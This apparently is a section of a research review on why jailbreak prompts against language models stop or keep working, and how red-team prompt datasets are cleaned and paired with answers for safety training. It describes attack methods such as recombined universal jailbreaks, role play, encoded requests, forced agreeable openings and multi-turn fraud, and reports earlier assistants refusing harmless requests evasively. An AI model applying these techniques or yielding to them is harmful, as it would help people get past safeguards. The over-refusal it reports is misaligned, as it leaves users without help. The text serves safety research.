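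Attackers can also reuse the ideas behind a jailbreak without reusing its exact words. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and used a program to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They were looking for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that they found hundreds against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weakest models, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the parts came from public forums and code collections, where an attacker could find them in about 15 minutes.

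The program assembled new prompts and kept searching for ones that worked, so this was not a pure replay. But it suggests that a technique can remain useful after developers have blocked the exact prompts that first used it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that some of the techniques people have discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns, transfer well between models.

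### Why most stored prompts fail

The most obvious reason successful attacks stop working is that developers train their models on them. Meta did this with Llama 2, using conversations from red teaming by more than 350 people as training data. On average, each new version rejected about 90% of the prompts that had worked on earlier versions.

Live attackers still found new weaknesses. On the smallest Llama 2 model, red teamers initially wrote 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour, which fell to 0.45 after several rounds of attacks and retraining. That 75% drop is a large improvement, but it is smaller than the 90% figure even though it took several rounds.

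The 90% may also overstate what training achieved, because some of the original successes were probably lucky. Suppose that 100 prompts each have a 10% chance of working per try. About ten will work the first time, and the red teamers save those. If they send the same ten to the same model again, only about one will work, which is a 90% rejection rate without any retraining. Real prompts vary, and some work nearly every time, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole figure. A developer could estimate the effect of luck by sending the saved prompts to the old model again and comparing its rejection rate with the retrained model's.

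#### Public prompts in the training data

Models may also have been trained on the public collections, as Diao and colleagues suggest. This is plausible, since anyone can download the collections and developers need examples of harmful requests. But it is an inference, because developers rarely publish their full training data and a refusal doesn't show whether the prompt was in it.

A good test would compare public prompts with equally difficult unpublished ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) comes fairly close. It used 32 harmful requests from red teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, half of them adapted from Anthropic's 2022 conversations. The researchers chose them partly because developers had used such examples to guide safety training. One of the 32 worked on GPT-4 when sent unchanged, and none worked on Claude v1.3.

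They then disguised the 32 requests with a combination of jailbreak techniques, and 94% worked on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. For 317 new requests that GPT-4 had written for the study, the rates were 93% and 87%. If the developers had trained their models on the 32 older requests, that training gave little or no extra protection against the disguised versions. The comparison doesn't show whether it helped against the plain versions, because the researchers had removed any new request that either model would answer without a disguise.

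#### Alarming words

Many stored prompts are also easy to recognise. Diao and colleagues suggest that human prompts fail because they are too simple. Golchin and Wetter argue more specifically that the prompts contain words and phrases that clearly suggest a crime, and that models have learned to refuse prompts containing them.

Researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful aim. Average success rates rose from about 11% or lower to roughly 88% for AdvBench, 79% for HarmBench and 88% for StrongREJECT. All ten models became much more likely to give a harmful answer.

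This is strong evidence that models respond to the form of a request as well as its purpose. It is weaker evidence that they respond to alarming words in particular, because the rewriting could also move a request from the real world into a setting such as a game. Fictional settings are a common jailbreak technique, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the wording. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers, so any misunderstanding of a prompt's aim could have affected both steps.

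Golchin and Wetter suggest that developers' training and tests rely too much on the same alarming words. That would explain their results, but they inferred it from how the models behaved, without seeing the developers' data.

#### A stored prompt can't change course

*Jailbroken* shows how much an attacker loses by being unable to switch approach after a refusal. Wei and colleagues found that one popular public jailbreak worked on 75% of their 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. But for every request, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked on Claude, and at least one worked on GPT-4. Someone who tried only the public jailbreak might therefore have wrongly concluded that Claude was safe.

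This calculation assumes an attacker who can try every prompt on a fixed list and recognise a success. It doesn't account for the attacker learning from the model's replies, so it probably understates what a skilled person could do.

#### More capable models

Stored prompts may also fail because newer models are better at working out what a user is trying to do. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of models, one attacking and the other defending. Attacks succeeded much less often once the defender scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions they used to measure general ability.

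A stored prompt resembles an attacker whose ability never improves, so it should become less effective as models get better. But Panfilov and colleagues did not test stored prompts; their attacking models wrote new ones and could usually adapt to the defender's replies. More capable models have also often had more safety training, and the researchers had no good public measure of how much each had received.

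Some evidence suggests that safety training matters separately from capability. Four early Llama models, including three sizes of Llama 2, were much harder to attack than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which may also be why Llama 2 did better than the more capable GPT-4 on Anthropic's old opening messages.

### Why some prompts still work

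Wei and colleagues proposed two causes that researchers still use to explain successful jailbreaks. They called them competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

#### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to produce natural text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker may give instructions that seem harmless but make a refusal awkward or unlikely.

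Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the way developers carry out reinforcement learning. They use the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, its training tries to maximise

score(answer) − β × ln(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)) + γ × ln P_new(ordinary text)

The first term rewards answers that people would prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The second penalises the model for moving too far from its behaviour before this stage of training. P_old and P_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after the change, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The third term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Developers choose β and γ, the weights on the second and third terms.

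Some invented numbers show how the second term could make certain jailbreaks hard to train away. Suppose the old model would refuse a plain harmful request 10% of the time, and the developer wants a refusal rate of 50%. The logarithm for a refusal is then

ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.6

Now suppose an attacker has phrased the request so that the old model would refuse only once in a million tries. The logarithm becomes

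ln(0.5 / 0.000001) = 13.1

The penalty for refusing is about eight times as large, so the reward for refusing has to be much larger to outweigh it. This shows why safety training can conflict with keeping the model's earlier behaviour, though it doesn't make the jailbreak impossible to fix.

The experimental evidence is more limited. In one test, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence, and it answered seven of the 32 harmful requests. When they told it to begin with a neutral greeting instead, it answered two. In another test, they gave it rules that prohibited the usual ways of refusing, and it answered eight. When they reversed the rules, it answered none.

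Both results fit the theory, since the prompts worked better when they put more pressure on the model not to refuse. With only 32 requests, the difference between seven and two could easily be chance, but the difference between eight and zero is harder to attribute to chance. Neither test shows what was happening inside the model.

#### Mismatched generalisation

A model first learns from a wide range of text, then goes through safety training on a much narrower range of examples. It may therefore understand a kind of request that its safety training never covered. If so, it can follow the request without applying what it learned about refusing.

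Wei and colleagues tested this by encoding harmful requests as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each answered about a third of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. In this case the more capable model was less safe because it had gained an ability that its safety training didn't cover.

A more capable model may be better at recognising suspicious requests, as Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest, but it also gives attackers more ways to phrase them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem unless safety training also became broader.

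If safety training covers a limited range of prompts, combining several techniques should produce prompts further outside that range. The Claude results fit this prediction. Used separately, three techniques worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of the 32 requests. That is at most 54% of the requests in total, and less if any techniques worked on the same ones. Combined in a single prompt, the three techniques worked on 66%, which must include some requests where none of them had worked separately.

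*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea. It hypothesises that attacks can succeed in combination even if a model resists each one by itself, and treats its experiments as support for mismatched generalisation. But combined attacks can't fully separate the two causes, because a prompt that combines several techniques is more unusual and may also put more pressure on the model to follow instructions.

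An earlier result has the same ambiguity. Shaikh and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to reason step by step before answering the HarmfulQ questions, and its share of safe answers fell from 78% to 25%. The instruction may have competed with the model's training to refuse, or it may have produced a kind of answer that safety training hadn't covered. Shaikh and colleagues said the exact mechanism was hard to identify.

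#### How strong is the explanation?

Wei and colleagues described their two causes as hypotheses. They couldn't inspect the training data or internal workings of GPT-4 and Claude, so they had only indirect evidence. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis, and says that researchers don't understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks.

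Claude v1.3 provides some of the best evidence that it matters which attacks safety training covers. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, a kind of attack that had worked on one of the company's 2022 models. Every role-play jailbreak they tried on Claude failed, while other kinds of attack still worked. Claude also refused a harmless request written in the form of a role-play jailbreak, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse the form itself.

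DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits the same pattern. It refused every plain request but failed completely against a jailbreak that was already public. Struppek and colleagues' test doesn't show whether DeepSeek had not trained the model against that jailbreak or had done so without success.

Wei and colleagues also argued that jailbreaks may be an unavoidable result of existing safety training. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that developers can now defend against a very wide range of known techniques. This doesn't disprove the argument, because FAR.AI tested complete systems, whose safeguards can include filters and monitors as well as training. The models might still be vulnerable without the filters and monitors.

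## How are raw prompts sorted and cleaned?

Researchers who reuse Anthropic's 2022 red-team conversations usually keep only the first message of each, discard messages that ask for nothing harmful, and sort the rest by type of harm. For the ALERT benchmark, Tedeschi and colleagues started with 38,961 conversations and kept about 10,000 opening messages, roughly a quarter.

The raw prompts need sorting and cleaning because the crowdworkers were trying to break a model, and nobody asked them to write self-contained questions or cover every topic evenly. Their messages include small talk, opinions, near-duplicates, personal details and remarks that make sense only in context. Some serious harms hardly appear in the data.

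### How ALERT selected its prompts

Tedeschi and colleagues first drew up 32 categories of harm in six groups: hate speech and discrimination, criminal planning, controlled substances, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and weapons. They wrote a list of keywords for each category, such as "cocaine" and "heroin" for the drugs category.

Many of the opening messages were harmless, such as a request for a new workout routine. What happened to a message depended on its keywords:

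1. If its keywords all came from one category, the message went into that category.
2. If they came from several categories, a classifier chose the most likely one.
3. If it had no keywords, Llama Guard decided whether it was relevant to safety. The classifier sorted the relevant messages, and the researchers discarded the rest.

The first rule is the weakest because a keyword indicates a message's topic but not its author's intent. For example, a message asking what to buy a gay friend for his wedding contains a keyword from the category for hatred of LGBTQ+ people. The procedure as described has no later step that would check whether that message was harmful.

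Tedeschi and colleagues checked 100 items from the keyword and classifier steps and found that 94% were right. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 97%, which would mean roughly 300 to 1,300 errors among 10,000 prompts. The sample also averages only about three prompts per category, too few to show which categories are unreliable.

Llama Guard agreed with human judgement on 97% of another 100 samples. But ALERT also uses Llama Guard to judge models' replies. If Llama Guard fails to recognise some kind of harm, the benchmark may lack prompts about that harm and also miss unsafe replies involving it.

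#### Zero-shot classification

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a zero-shot classifier can sort text into categories without labelled examples of each one. ALERT uses bart-large-mnli, which learned the more general task of deciding whether one piece of text implies another. To sort a prompt, a program turns each category into a sentence, such as "This text is about theft", and the classifier scores how strongly the prompt implies that sentence.

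The program then converts the scores into probabilities. If category i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

e^(zᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(z) over all the candidate categories)

Suppose someone asks how to steal a bottle of whisky. The message has keywords for both theft and alcohol, and the classifier might give theft a score of 2 and alcohol a score of 1. The probability of theft is then

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

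so the prompt goes into the theft category.

This method lets researchers change their categories by rewriting a few labels. Its main drawback is that the probabilities always add up to 1 across the categories, so one category will get the highest probability even if none fits. ALERT therefore needs Llama Guard to remove irrelevant messages before the classifier sorts those without keywords.

#### Filling gaps with templates

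After collecting the attacks, Anthropic had reviewers tag 1,000 transcripts by topic. Ganguli and colleagues report that relatively few concerned child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking, terrorism or animal abuse. The reviewers often used the tag "other", which suggests that no fixed list of topics will cover everything attackers try.

Tedeschi and colleagues wanted at least 100 prompts in every category and used templates to reach that number. A template is a sentence with blanks, such as a request for help to evade or cheat on taxes in a particular state. A program fills the blanks from prepared lists, and a language model rewords the results. This brought ALERT to about 15,000 prompts, about a third of which come from templates.

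Templates are an easy way to fill a gap, but they add less variety than one would expect from the number of prompts they produce. A template with two verbs and fifty states would produce 100 tax prompts, enough to meet the minimum for a category, but all of them would ask for essentially the same thing. Rewording a request doesn't add a new idea for an attack.

ALERT's overall score weights each category by its size, so even a category with 100 prompts has little effect on it. One hundred prompts are only 0.7% of 15,000, so a model could give an unsafe reply to every one of them and still score 99.3% overall. The category scores are more informative for rare but serious harms. Separate categories also let users leave out topics that their own policy allows, such as cannabis.

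### Opinions that ask for nothing

Some messages are offensive without asking the model to do anything. A model that agrees with a bigoted opinion fails differently from one that explains how to commit a crime. Markasserithodi and colleagues wanted to train their CHASE model against the second kind of failure, so they removed statements from their data.

Their prompts came from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which is largely a reworking of Anthropic's attacks. Its prompts are opening questions from those attacks and from one other collection. Alpaca, an early open model, wrote several answers to each, and people labelled every pair of prompt and answer as safe or unsafe.

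Markasserithodi and colleagues took the unsafe examples from the smaller of the two BeaverTails releases and found that many of the prompts were statements or opinions. They used bart-large-mnli to label each prompt as "This is a question," "This is a declaration," or "This is a prompt." They discarded the declarations, which left about 14,000 examples. The release has about 17,300 unsafe pairs, so the filter seems to have removed roughly a fifth of them.

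There is some evidence that different kinds of failure should be kept apart, at least in testing. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) ranked models on newly generated harmful requests and compared the result with the same models' average on nine existing safety tests. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016 (1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones). Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and two measured whether their output contained harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.67.

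The grammar of a prompt doesn't always show what its writer wants. For example, "I need my ex-girlfriend's new address" is a request phrased as a statement, and "Aren't people from that town all thieves?" is mainly an opinion phrased as a question.

The choice of labels could also cause mistakes, because many requests are both a "question" and a "prompt", and the probability may be split between those two labels. If a request gets 0.32 for "question", 0.30 for "prompt" and 0.38 for "declaration", a program that picks the most likely label will discard it, even though the two labels for requests worth keeping add up to 0.62. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report checking this filter against human labels.

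#### What the "unsafe" label covers

BeaverTails labels each pair of prompt and answer as safe or unsafe, not the prompt alone. Selecting the unsafe pairs can therefore include harmless prompts that Alpaca answered badly and exclude harmful prompts that it answered safely every time. The resulting set of prompts partly reflects the weaknesses of one old model.

The 14,000 examples must also repeat some prompts, because Ji and colleagues report only 7,774 distinct prompts in the smaller release. About three quarters of those prompts have three answers each, and nearly all the others have six or more. A researcher who counts examples could easily overestimate how many different requests a model has been trained on.

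### Sorting by hand

Human readers can recognise that a request for an ex-girlfriend's address could be harmful. In *AURORA-M*, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) prepared safety data for an open multilingual model of the same name. They took the opening messages from Anthropic's red-team attacks and removed by hand those that did not match a list of concerns based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The list covered harm to oneself or others, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, illegal acts, violations of privacy or rights, and attempts to get around safety controls.

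They also added prompts made from templates. A further round of checking, partly automated, removed short refusals and near-copies and left 4,000 instructions.

Hand-sorting is slow, and two people may well sort the same messages differently, given how often Anthropic's reviewers disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Someone also still has to decide what counts as harmful. Eight of ALERT's 32 categories concern hate speech, which the Aurora-M list does not mention by name. The same insult could therefore be kept in one data set and removed from the other, even if both were sorted correctly.

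### Near-copies

The crowdworkers repeatedly asked for insults, so Anthropic's data contains many near-duplicate prompts. These can inflate a model's score when used in a test, as the near-duplicates in AdvBench do, and they give one kind of request too much weight in training.

A program can find near-copies by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

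similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

Deniz and colleagues treat prompts with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates, so they would keep only one of these two.

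Any cutoff will lead to some mistakes. "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" and "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" may have very similar embeddings, but a model should probably treat them differently. The insult requests are not completely redundant either, because a model might refuse to insult one group but agree to insult another. Keeping a few prompts from each template would preserve some of that information without letting the template dominate the dataset.

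### Personal information

Anthropic's data included a cluster of 916 attacks meant to get personal information out of the model. Before releasing the collection, Ganguli and colleagues searched it with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a certain form. A simple one for US social security numbers would match three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits.

The researchers read what the search had found and concluded that the model had invented some of the details, including addresses. They couldn't easily check others, such as social security and driving licence numbers, so they removed these too as a precaution.

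A pattern search for personal information works well for numbers in a standard format but is much less reliable for names or for descriptions such as "the blue house opposite the station". Discarding every conversation with a match also removes examples of privacy attacks, which developers need to train a model to resist them.

Masking the details avoids some of that loss. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter's training set from machine-generated requests and public conversations. They removed or masked names, addresses, phone numbers and account details wherever the safety label did not depend on them. A model can still learn from a masked example to refuse to find someone's phone number, without seeing a real number it could memorise.

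### What is lost with the later messages

Tedeschi and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and Nakamura and colleagues kept only the attacker's first message. Nakamura and colleagues explain that conversations with several rounds were poorly suited to the training they planned. Keeping only the first message also avoids references to the old model's replies.

Even first messages can be hard to understand without context. The prompts in BeaverTails average fewer than 14 words, and Ji and colleagues added context to those that seemed too short or incomplete. The added context makes the prompts more usable, but it is partly the researchers' guess at what the attacker meant.

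The larger problem is that harm that builds up over several messages disappears. For example, a user might first ask for a warm birthday message to a grandmother from her grandson Tom, then ask the model to add that Tom has a new phone number. The user's plan to commit fraud becomes clear only in the third message, which asks the model to say that Tom has lost his wallet and needs money today, and mentions that the real Tom must not find out.

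| Part kept | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| First message | It is a harmless request, so a filter discards it and the attack is lost |
| Last message | It doesn't explain who Tom is or who will receive the message |
| Whole conversation | The attack is intact, but the later requests refer to drafts by an old model |

Keeping the first message in the data with a harmful label taken from the whole conversation could be worse, because training a model to refuse that message would teach it to refuse birthday messages.

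The loss could be large, since about 92% of the successful attacks in Scale AI's 2024 study needed more than one message. Scale AI's attackers were more experienced than Anthropic's crowdworkers, so the share may be lower in Anthropic's 2022 data. Tedeschi and colleagues do not report how many of the openings they discarded led to something harmful. Anthropic's attackers rated each conversation, so a researcher could estimate the number by counting the discarded openings from attacks they rated as successful.

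Another option is to keep the whole conversation and mark where the harm begins. Yu and colleagues do this within single replies by finding the first sentence that shows clear evidence of harm. They label versions of the reply that stop before that sentence as safe and versions that include it as unsafe. If each message in a conversation were labeled in a similar way, the request for a birthday message could stay in the data, labeled as harmless.

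### Keeping test prompts out of the training data

A test can overstate a model's safety if the model was trained on the same prompts. Removing only exact copies is not enough, because a model may also do well on lightly reworded prompts without having learned to handle new ones.

Splitting a collection at random can easily go wrong. Suppose a researcher puts a random 10% of BeaverTails' prompt-and-answer pairs into a test set. If a prompt has three answers and one of its pairs is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is

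1 − 0.1² = 0.99

Nearly every such test prompt would therefore also be a training prompt. Putting everything that comes from the same prompt, template or conversation on the same side of the split solves this.

Yu and colleagues followed this rule with whole conversations. They removed duplicates and divided about 8,900 full conversations into training, validation and test sets. They then cut the training and validation replies into shorter pieces, producing more than 52,000 partial conversations. If they had cut the replies before dividing the conversations, a model might have trained on the first three sentences of a reply and been tested on the first four.

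For CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues drew 100 evaluation prompts from BeaverTails' test set. These are separate from the training prompts only if BeaverTails puts all the answers to a prompt in the same set. The researchers also used 100 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, which is a better check on whether the training works beyond BeaverTails.

To test Aurora-M, Nakamura and colleagues produced 40 English prompts, partly with GPT-4 and partly by hand, and translated them into six other languages, for a total of 280. The translations show whether safety training carries over between languages, but the set contains only 40 different requests.

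#### Collections with a common source

Different collections can contain the same prompts. ALERT, BeaverTails and the Aurora-M data all draw on Anthropic's conversations, so a developer who trains a model on one and tests it on another may be testing it on prompts it saw in training. Some prompts may also differ slightly between collections, for example where Ji and colleagues added context, and a search for exact matches would miss those.

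Embeddings can help here too. To measure how new a set of prompts is, Deniz and colleagues find the distance from each one to the most similar prompt in an existing test, then take the average:

novelty = average over new prompts of (distance to the nearest existing prompt)

A few prompts can be close copies even when the average difference between prompts is high. A safer way to separate training and test data would be to compare each test prompt with its nearest training prompt and remove any that are too close.

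Splitting the data can't stop other developers from training on a public test, so Deniz and colleagues generate new prompts for each round of testing. In one comparison, Google's Gemma 3 models scored within 1.1 percentage points of each other on existing safety tests. On new prompts, the smallest model gave acceptable responses 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gap on the old tests to those tests having become too easy, so it isn't evidence that the models had memorised them.

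Changing the prompts every time makes it harder to compare results, since one set may be more difficult than another. Deniz and colleagues address this by generating several sets independently and checking whether the models rank in a similar order on each.

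## What answers are the prompts paired with?

Developers pair a red-team prompt either with a safe answer for the model to copy or with two answers, one marked as better. Even when a person wrote the prompt, a language model usually writes the answers, and people choose between them or correct them. Depending on the answers chosen, the model might learn to refuse a harmful request in one line, explain why it won't help, or help with the harmless part.

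### Bare refusals, explanations and partial help

Tedeschi and colleagues compare a bare refusal with an explained refusal to a user who asks how to buy and use illegal drugs. The table also includes an invented example of a safe partial answer.

| Kind of answer | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | An apology and a statement that the assistant can't help |
| Explained refusal | A refusal, the health and legal risks, and advice to see a medical professional about addiction |
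| Safe partial answer | No help with buying drugs, but the signs of an overdose and what to do about one |

A bare refusal is easy to write and contains nothing dangerous. But Tedeschi and colleagues argue that a model that relies on bare refusals is more likely to refuse harmless questions too. A bare refusal may also be less safe for the user because, for example, it doesn't tell someone with an addiction where to get help.

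Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to train models to give safe partial answers. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. OpenAI's method scores the answer instead. The penalty for an unsafe answer grows with the severity of the harm, and the model is rewarded for helping directly or for pointing the user towards something safer. This suits questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, where refusing would leave many honest users without help.

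The method needs a scorer that can distinguish harmless detail from real help with a crime. This is harder than recognising a refusal, and automated ratings of difficult replies often differ from people's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering something constructive.

### Safe answers for the model to copy

Nakamura and colleagues first had GPT-4 answer the prompts in Aurora-M's safety data, but most of its answers were evasive. They therefore had Aurora-M expand the answers, then read the results and edited or discarded any that were unsafe.

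For about 1,000 prompts, the researchers also wrote answers by hand or had an early version of Aurora-M write them. Five of the researchers reviewed and edited the machine-written answers. The finished set has about 5,000 prompts with answers.

The human check was important because the team was asking a model that had not yet had this safety training to write more about harmful requests. An answer can begin as a refusal and still end with harmful instructions. The check depends on reviewers noticing this, but the reviewers were machine learning professionals, who might miss a dangerous detail about chemistry or biology.

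#### Training on harmful answers too

Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, tested whether harmful answers could also be useful in training. ChatGPT, rather than human red-teamers, wrote their 1,960 harmful questions and then played both sides of conversations about them. The resulting dataset, HarmfulQA, is one of the collections that Diao and colleagues later labelled as human red teaming.

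The researchers collected 9,536 conversations with safe answers. They then used a jailbreak to get harmful versions of the assistant's replies and obtained 7,356 usable conversations.

Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss. For an answer of n tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Reducing the loss makes the answer more likely. Bhardwaj and Poria left the attacker's messages out of the sum, so the model learned to write the replies and not the attacks.

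For harmful answers, they raised the loss instead. But this loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped giving the harmful answer. In their experiments, continuing to raise it made the model stop producing text.

They therefore gave harmful answers a tenth of the normal weight. Whenever the loss on a harmful answer rose above 1, they lowered it again by briefly training the model towards that answer. After 200 training steps, they stopped using the harmful answers.

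Even with these precautions, training was unstable, and the resulting model was easier to attack than one trained without the harmful answers. The researchers also needed a lot of ordinary training data to keep the model from losing its other abilities. In the version without harmful answers, safety conversations made up only 18% of the 41,580 training examples.

### Pairs of answers

It is often easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. A scorer can learn from choices like those of Anthropic's attackers if the developer treats the difference between two scores as a prediction:

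chance that A is better than B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to a probability. If the scorer scores A at 2 and B at 1, the predicted chance that A is better is σ(1), or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the attackers' choices more probable.

Choosing between two replies doesn't require anyone to define harm or write an ideal answer, but "better" only means better than the other reply. When an attacker picks the more harmful reply, the other one automatically counts as better, even if it is a stock phrase.

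Bai and colleagues suspect that this helped make Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive. They suspect that the instructions for some of the data, which asked workers simply to choose the more harmless reply, also contributed. When they later compared finished models, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

A model can be harmless simply by refusing to help. Ganguli and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also training their scorer on separate comparisons of helpfulness.

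#### The loss in direct preference optimisation

Instead of a separate scorer, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the change in the model's own probabilities as the score:

score of answer y = β × ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

An answer scores above zero if training has made it more likely and below zero if training has made it less likely. Putting these scores into the earlier formula, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the loss for one pair:

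loss = −ln σ( β × ln(P_new(y_w) / P_old(y_w)) − β × ln(P_new(y_l) / P_old(y_l)) )

- y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.
- P_new(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, given the prompt.
- P_old(y) is the probability from a copy of the model saved before this training.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The larger it is, the less the probabilities have to change to reduce the loss.

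The loss for the whole data set is the average over all pairs.

Suppose the old model gives a safe answer a probability of 0.01 and a harmful answer 0.04. At the start of training, the new and old models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Now suppose training reverses the two probabilities, and β is 0.5. The difference between the scores is

0.5 × ln(0.04 / 0.01) − 0.5 × ln(0.01 / 0.04) = 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39

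and the loss falls to

−ln σ(1.39) = −ln 0.80 = 0.22

Real answers are long, so their probabilities are far smaller than these, but only the ratios matter.

DPO's loss approaches zero as the gap between the scores grows, so widening the gap further brings less and less benefit. Bhardwaj and Poria's method lacked this built-in check.

However, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the safe answer has become more likely. In the example, the loss would also be 0.22 if the safe answer's probability halved to 0.005 and the harmful answer's fell to 0.00125. The model would then give both answers less often and would more often give other answers, which nobody has checked for safety.

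#### Pairs from two different models

Tedeschi and colleagues made a DPO dataset from the replies they had gathered for ALERT. For each prompt, they paired replies from two models and marked the safer model's reply as preferred, for example, Llama 2's over Alpaca's.

Labeling each reply by the model that wrote it takes little work, but the label may not reflect whether the reply is safe. Alpaca gave safe replies to 62% of ALERT's plain prompts. If every pair combined a Llama 2 reply with an Alpaca reply, about 62% of the pairs for those prompts would contain two safe replies. Training on such pairs can make a model sound like Llama 2, but it does little to help the model avoid harm.

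Tedeschi and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 explained its refusals well, so a model might improve just by learning to sound like it. GPT-4 tended to refuse without explaining why, so pairs that preferred its replies could teach a model to be curt. The researchers released the pairs without training a model on them, and warned that someone could reverse the labels to make a model less safe.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how much the source of the answers matters. They trained six small open models with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, using answers from different sources. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so the rates exclude partly harmful replies.

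| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average success rate | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best, according to a scorer | The model's own worst | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| The best from 11 models, according to a scorer | The worst from the same 11 | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| The original data set's, chosen by people | The original data set's | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
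| A larger open model's | The model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| The original data set's, chosen by people | The model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |

Models were safest when both answers were their own. Automatically preferring GPT-4o's answer led to almost four times as many successful attacks, although GPT-4o was much more capable than the models being trained. The pattern was similar with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. With general prompts, the source of the answers made little difference to scores on tests of general ability, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

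Wang and colleagues think that the models learned superficial differences between the answers. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from a model's own almost perfectly. When the researchers trained on these pairs, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. This makes sense because the DPO formula lets a model reduce the loss by making everything in GPT-4o's style more likely, whether or not it is safe.

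Three attempted fixes did not reveal which differences between the answers mattered. The tests used the data set's preferred answers and one model's own rejected answers. Matching the answers' average lengths changed the success rate from 51% to 49%. Matching their relevance to the prompt gave 53%, and removing stray formatting gave 60%.

Some of the harm may come from wrong or uninformative labels, which ALERT's method could also produce, rather than from the source of the answers. In the three worst sets, the researchers assumed that the outside answer was better, while in the two best a scorer compared the answers. Mixing answers from 11 models did much less damage when a scorer chose between them. Whatever the cause, the results support checking each pair and using the model's own answers where possible, as CHASE did when it collected refusals from the model it was training.

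### Answers that the model revises

A model's own answers are only useful as targets if some of them are safe. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that they had trained only to be helpful, and its first answers to red-team prompts were often harmful. Their method, Constitutional AI, has the model improve these answers by following written principles:

1. The assistant answers a red-team prompt.
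2. The researchers instruct it to criticise its answer, for example by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. They instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. They repeat the critique and the rewriting, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time, until they have four revisions.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app that the researchers invented for the example. The assistant then critiques its answer, noting that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The revised answer is an explained refusal that advises against the idea for those reasons.

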